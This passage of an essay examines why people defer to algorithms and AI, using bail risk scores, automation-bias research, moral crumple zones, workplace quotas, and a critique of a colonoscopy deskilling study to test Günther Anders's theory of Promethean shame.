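Kentucky provided an unusually good test of whether people follow a machine or the rules around it. Judges there already saw a score that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. In June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores, but the method of calculating the scores stayed the same.

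In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that lenient decisions in those cases rose by about half. The policy also required judges to consider the score, which Albright estimates they already did in about 80 per cent of cases. After accounting for this requirement, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Judges hardly needed a score to see that people with minor charges and no risk factors were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for this group also rose by about 15 percentage points.

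The machine had not become more accurate, so the change is hard to explain by greater respect for its record or a new sense of inferiority. Albright suggests that judges felt safer following the recommendation because, if a released defendant committed a crime, they could share the blame with whoever designed it. Albright inferred this from the judges' decisions and did not measure their fears. The judges may instead have read the recommendation as an instruction or found it a convenient default. Under any of these explanations, they were following the people who wrote the policy.

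For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk assessment scores strategically, to deal with conflicting pressures from the institutions around them. Judges who used the scores this way were not in awe of them.

The threat of blame can also make people more careful. One worker in Lee and colleagues' survey used ChatGPT to write up her professional training as a pharmacist, and double-checked the text because mistakes might lead to her suspension. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. The effect seems to depend on what people must answer for. A doctor who has to justify every wrong diagnosis has a reason to check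 the software, but having to justify every departure from it would give her a reason to follow it.

Skitka and her colleagues also traced errors of commission partly to a belief that automated aids have superior judgment. That belief is the first step of Anders's argument, but their explanation does not rely on his second step, that people are ashamed.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what can happen to people who work under such arrangements. Susienka borrowed its term through Karen Yeung. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Elish argued that an operator who takes the blame for an accident likewise protects the reputation of the automated system, despite having had little control over the system.

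One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but they had seldom flown by hand at that height because the automation normally did it.

Elish's operators may follow the machine simply because they expect to be blamed whatever happens, and following it is easier to defend at an inquiry. Anders overlooked this motive. When General Power blamed his pilot for the bomb that landed six kilometres off target, Anders took the remark as contempt for human beings, but Power may also have been protecting an expensive weapons system and the people who bought it.

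### Quotas and competition

Dawsey thinks Anders lost sight of the Marxist question of who writes the rules and who gains from them when he made mechanisation the source of Promethean shame. Owners, not machines, set production targets. They compete for profit, choose technology that serves it, and make workers keep up. In Dawsey's view, Anders treated this pressure as a flaw in the human psyche, and his theory risks becoming a "fetishism of technology". In Marxist usage, fetishism means mistaking a relation between people for a power that belongs to things.

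In the survey of office workers, a sales representative who risked losing the job for missing a daily quota told Lee and colleagues about using AI to save time and not having "much room to ponder over the result". An experimenter who counted the AI mistakes this person left uncorrected would call that overreliance, and Anders might see somebody ashamed of being slower than a machine. But without the quota, the same person might read every draft. An employer could test this by lifting the quota for a random half of the sales staff and comparing how many AI mistakes each half let through.

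Anders called the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist" and thought it taught workers obedience instead of solidarity. But he doubted that class could explain much about modern technology, and wrote that it would be absurd to distinguish "a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one". He was right about the bomb, which would kill both classes, but class does matter to the sales quota, which the manager sets and the representative has to meet.

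Anders also said that the products of technology were transforming people in both the East and the West. This is a fair challenge to Dawsey, since Soviet factories had production quotas even without private owners. Those quotas suggest that abolishing capitalism would not be enough to free workers from the pace of machines. But planners set the quotas, so the example does not show that the pressure came from the machines or from the workers' shame.

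The Marxist explanation also covers only part of the behaviour. It doesn't explain why a woman asks a chatbot whether her boyfriend is a narcissist, since no employer requires her to. But where people work under orders, it accounts for conduct that Anders attributed to shame, and it implies a different remedy. The sales representative needs a lower quota, and being told to respect human judgment more would not help.

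### Whether deferring makes people worse

Many professionals fear that relying on machines will weaken their skills. Scientific American reports a survey of American health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about this. If they are right, people who defer to a machine because they overestimate its superiority could lose so much skill that the machine becomes as superior as they believed.

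When the vet and her X-ray software disagreed, the software was right 69 per cent of the time. Suppose she follows it for years and her own score falls from 80 in 100 to 70, while the software's stays at 90. If their errors are still independent, the software is now right in 27 of their 34 disagreements, or 79 per cent. Relying on the software has weakened her judgment, which gives her more reason to rely on it. Student programmers in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* were in a similar position. When they got stuck, they asked the AI for more help instead of repairing their own understanding, a reliance the paper calls self-reinforcing.

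Laziness or a sales quota could start this loop without shame. Shame might come in later, if people notice that their skills have declined and lose the courage to try without the machine.

The best-known evidence that the loss is real comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. After that, they did examinations with or without the AI, assigned at random by date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

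Before exposure to AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their paper, they say only that exposure to AI might reduce detection.

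The paper is right to be cautious, because the study had no comparison clinics without AI. Another change that winter could therefore have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The doctors may have been busier and the patients healthier. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which would have indicated how carefully the doctors looked.

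Another of the study's figures is a reason for doubt. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, less than the 28.4 per cent they had found alone before it arrived. In randomised trials, such systems have raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If doctors had lost only their unaided skill, detection with the AI should probably have been higher than the earlier rate. The low figure suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or that doctors were looking less carefully on all days. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

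Even if the AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor can recover concentration by the next morning, without the retraining needed after forgetting what a flat polyp looks like. When ruling out other causes, the researchers argue that the skills of these doctors, who had on average more than 27 years of experience, are unlikely to change much in so short a time. That is a good argument, but it also counts against calling the effect "deskilling", as they do.

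The study also does not show that deferring to the AI caused the harm. The clinics switched the AI on and off automatically, and nobody recorded how often each doctor followed its marks. In a better trial, researchers would randomly assign clinics to receive the AI or wait for it, and regularly test every doctor without it. They could then compare doctors who had accepted nearly every mark with those who had kept searching for themselves.

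If such a trial confirmed the loss, Anders would be right that people can make themselves inferior to their machines by relying on them. But the doctors would be inferior at finding polyps, a skill they could practise. A doctor might well be ashamed of missing growths she would once have caught, and she would be judging herself against her own work in the autumn of 2021.
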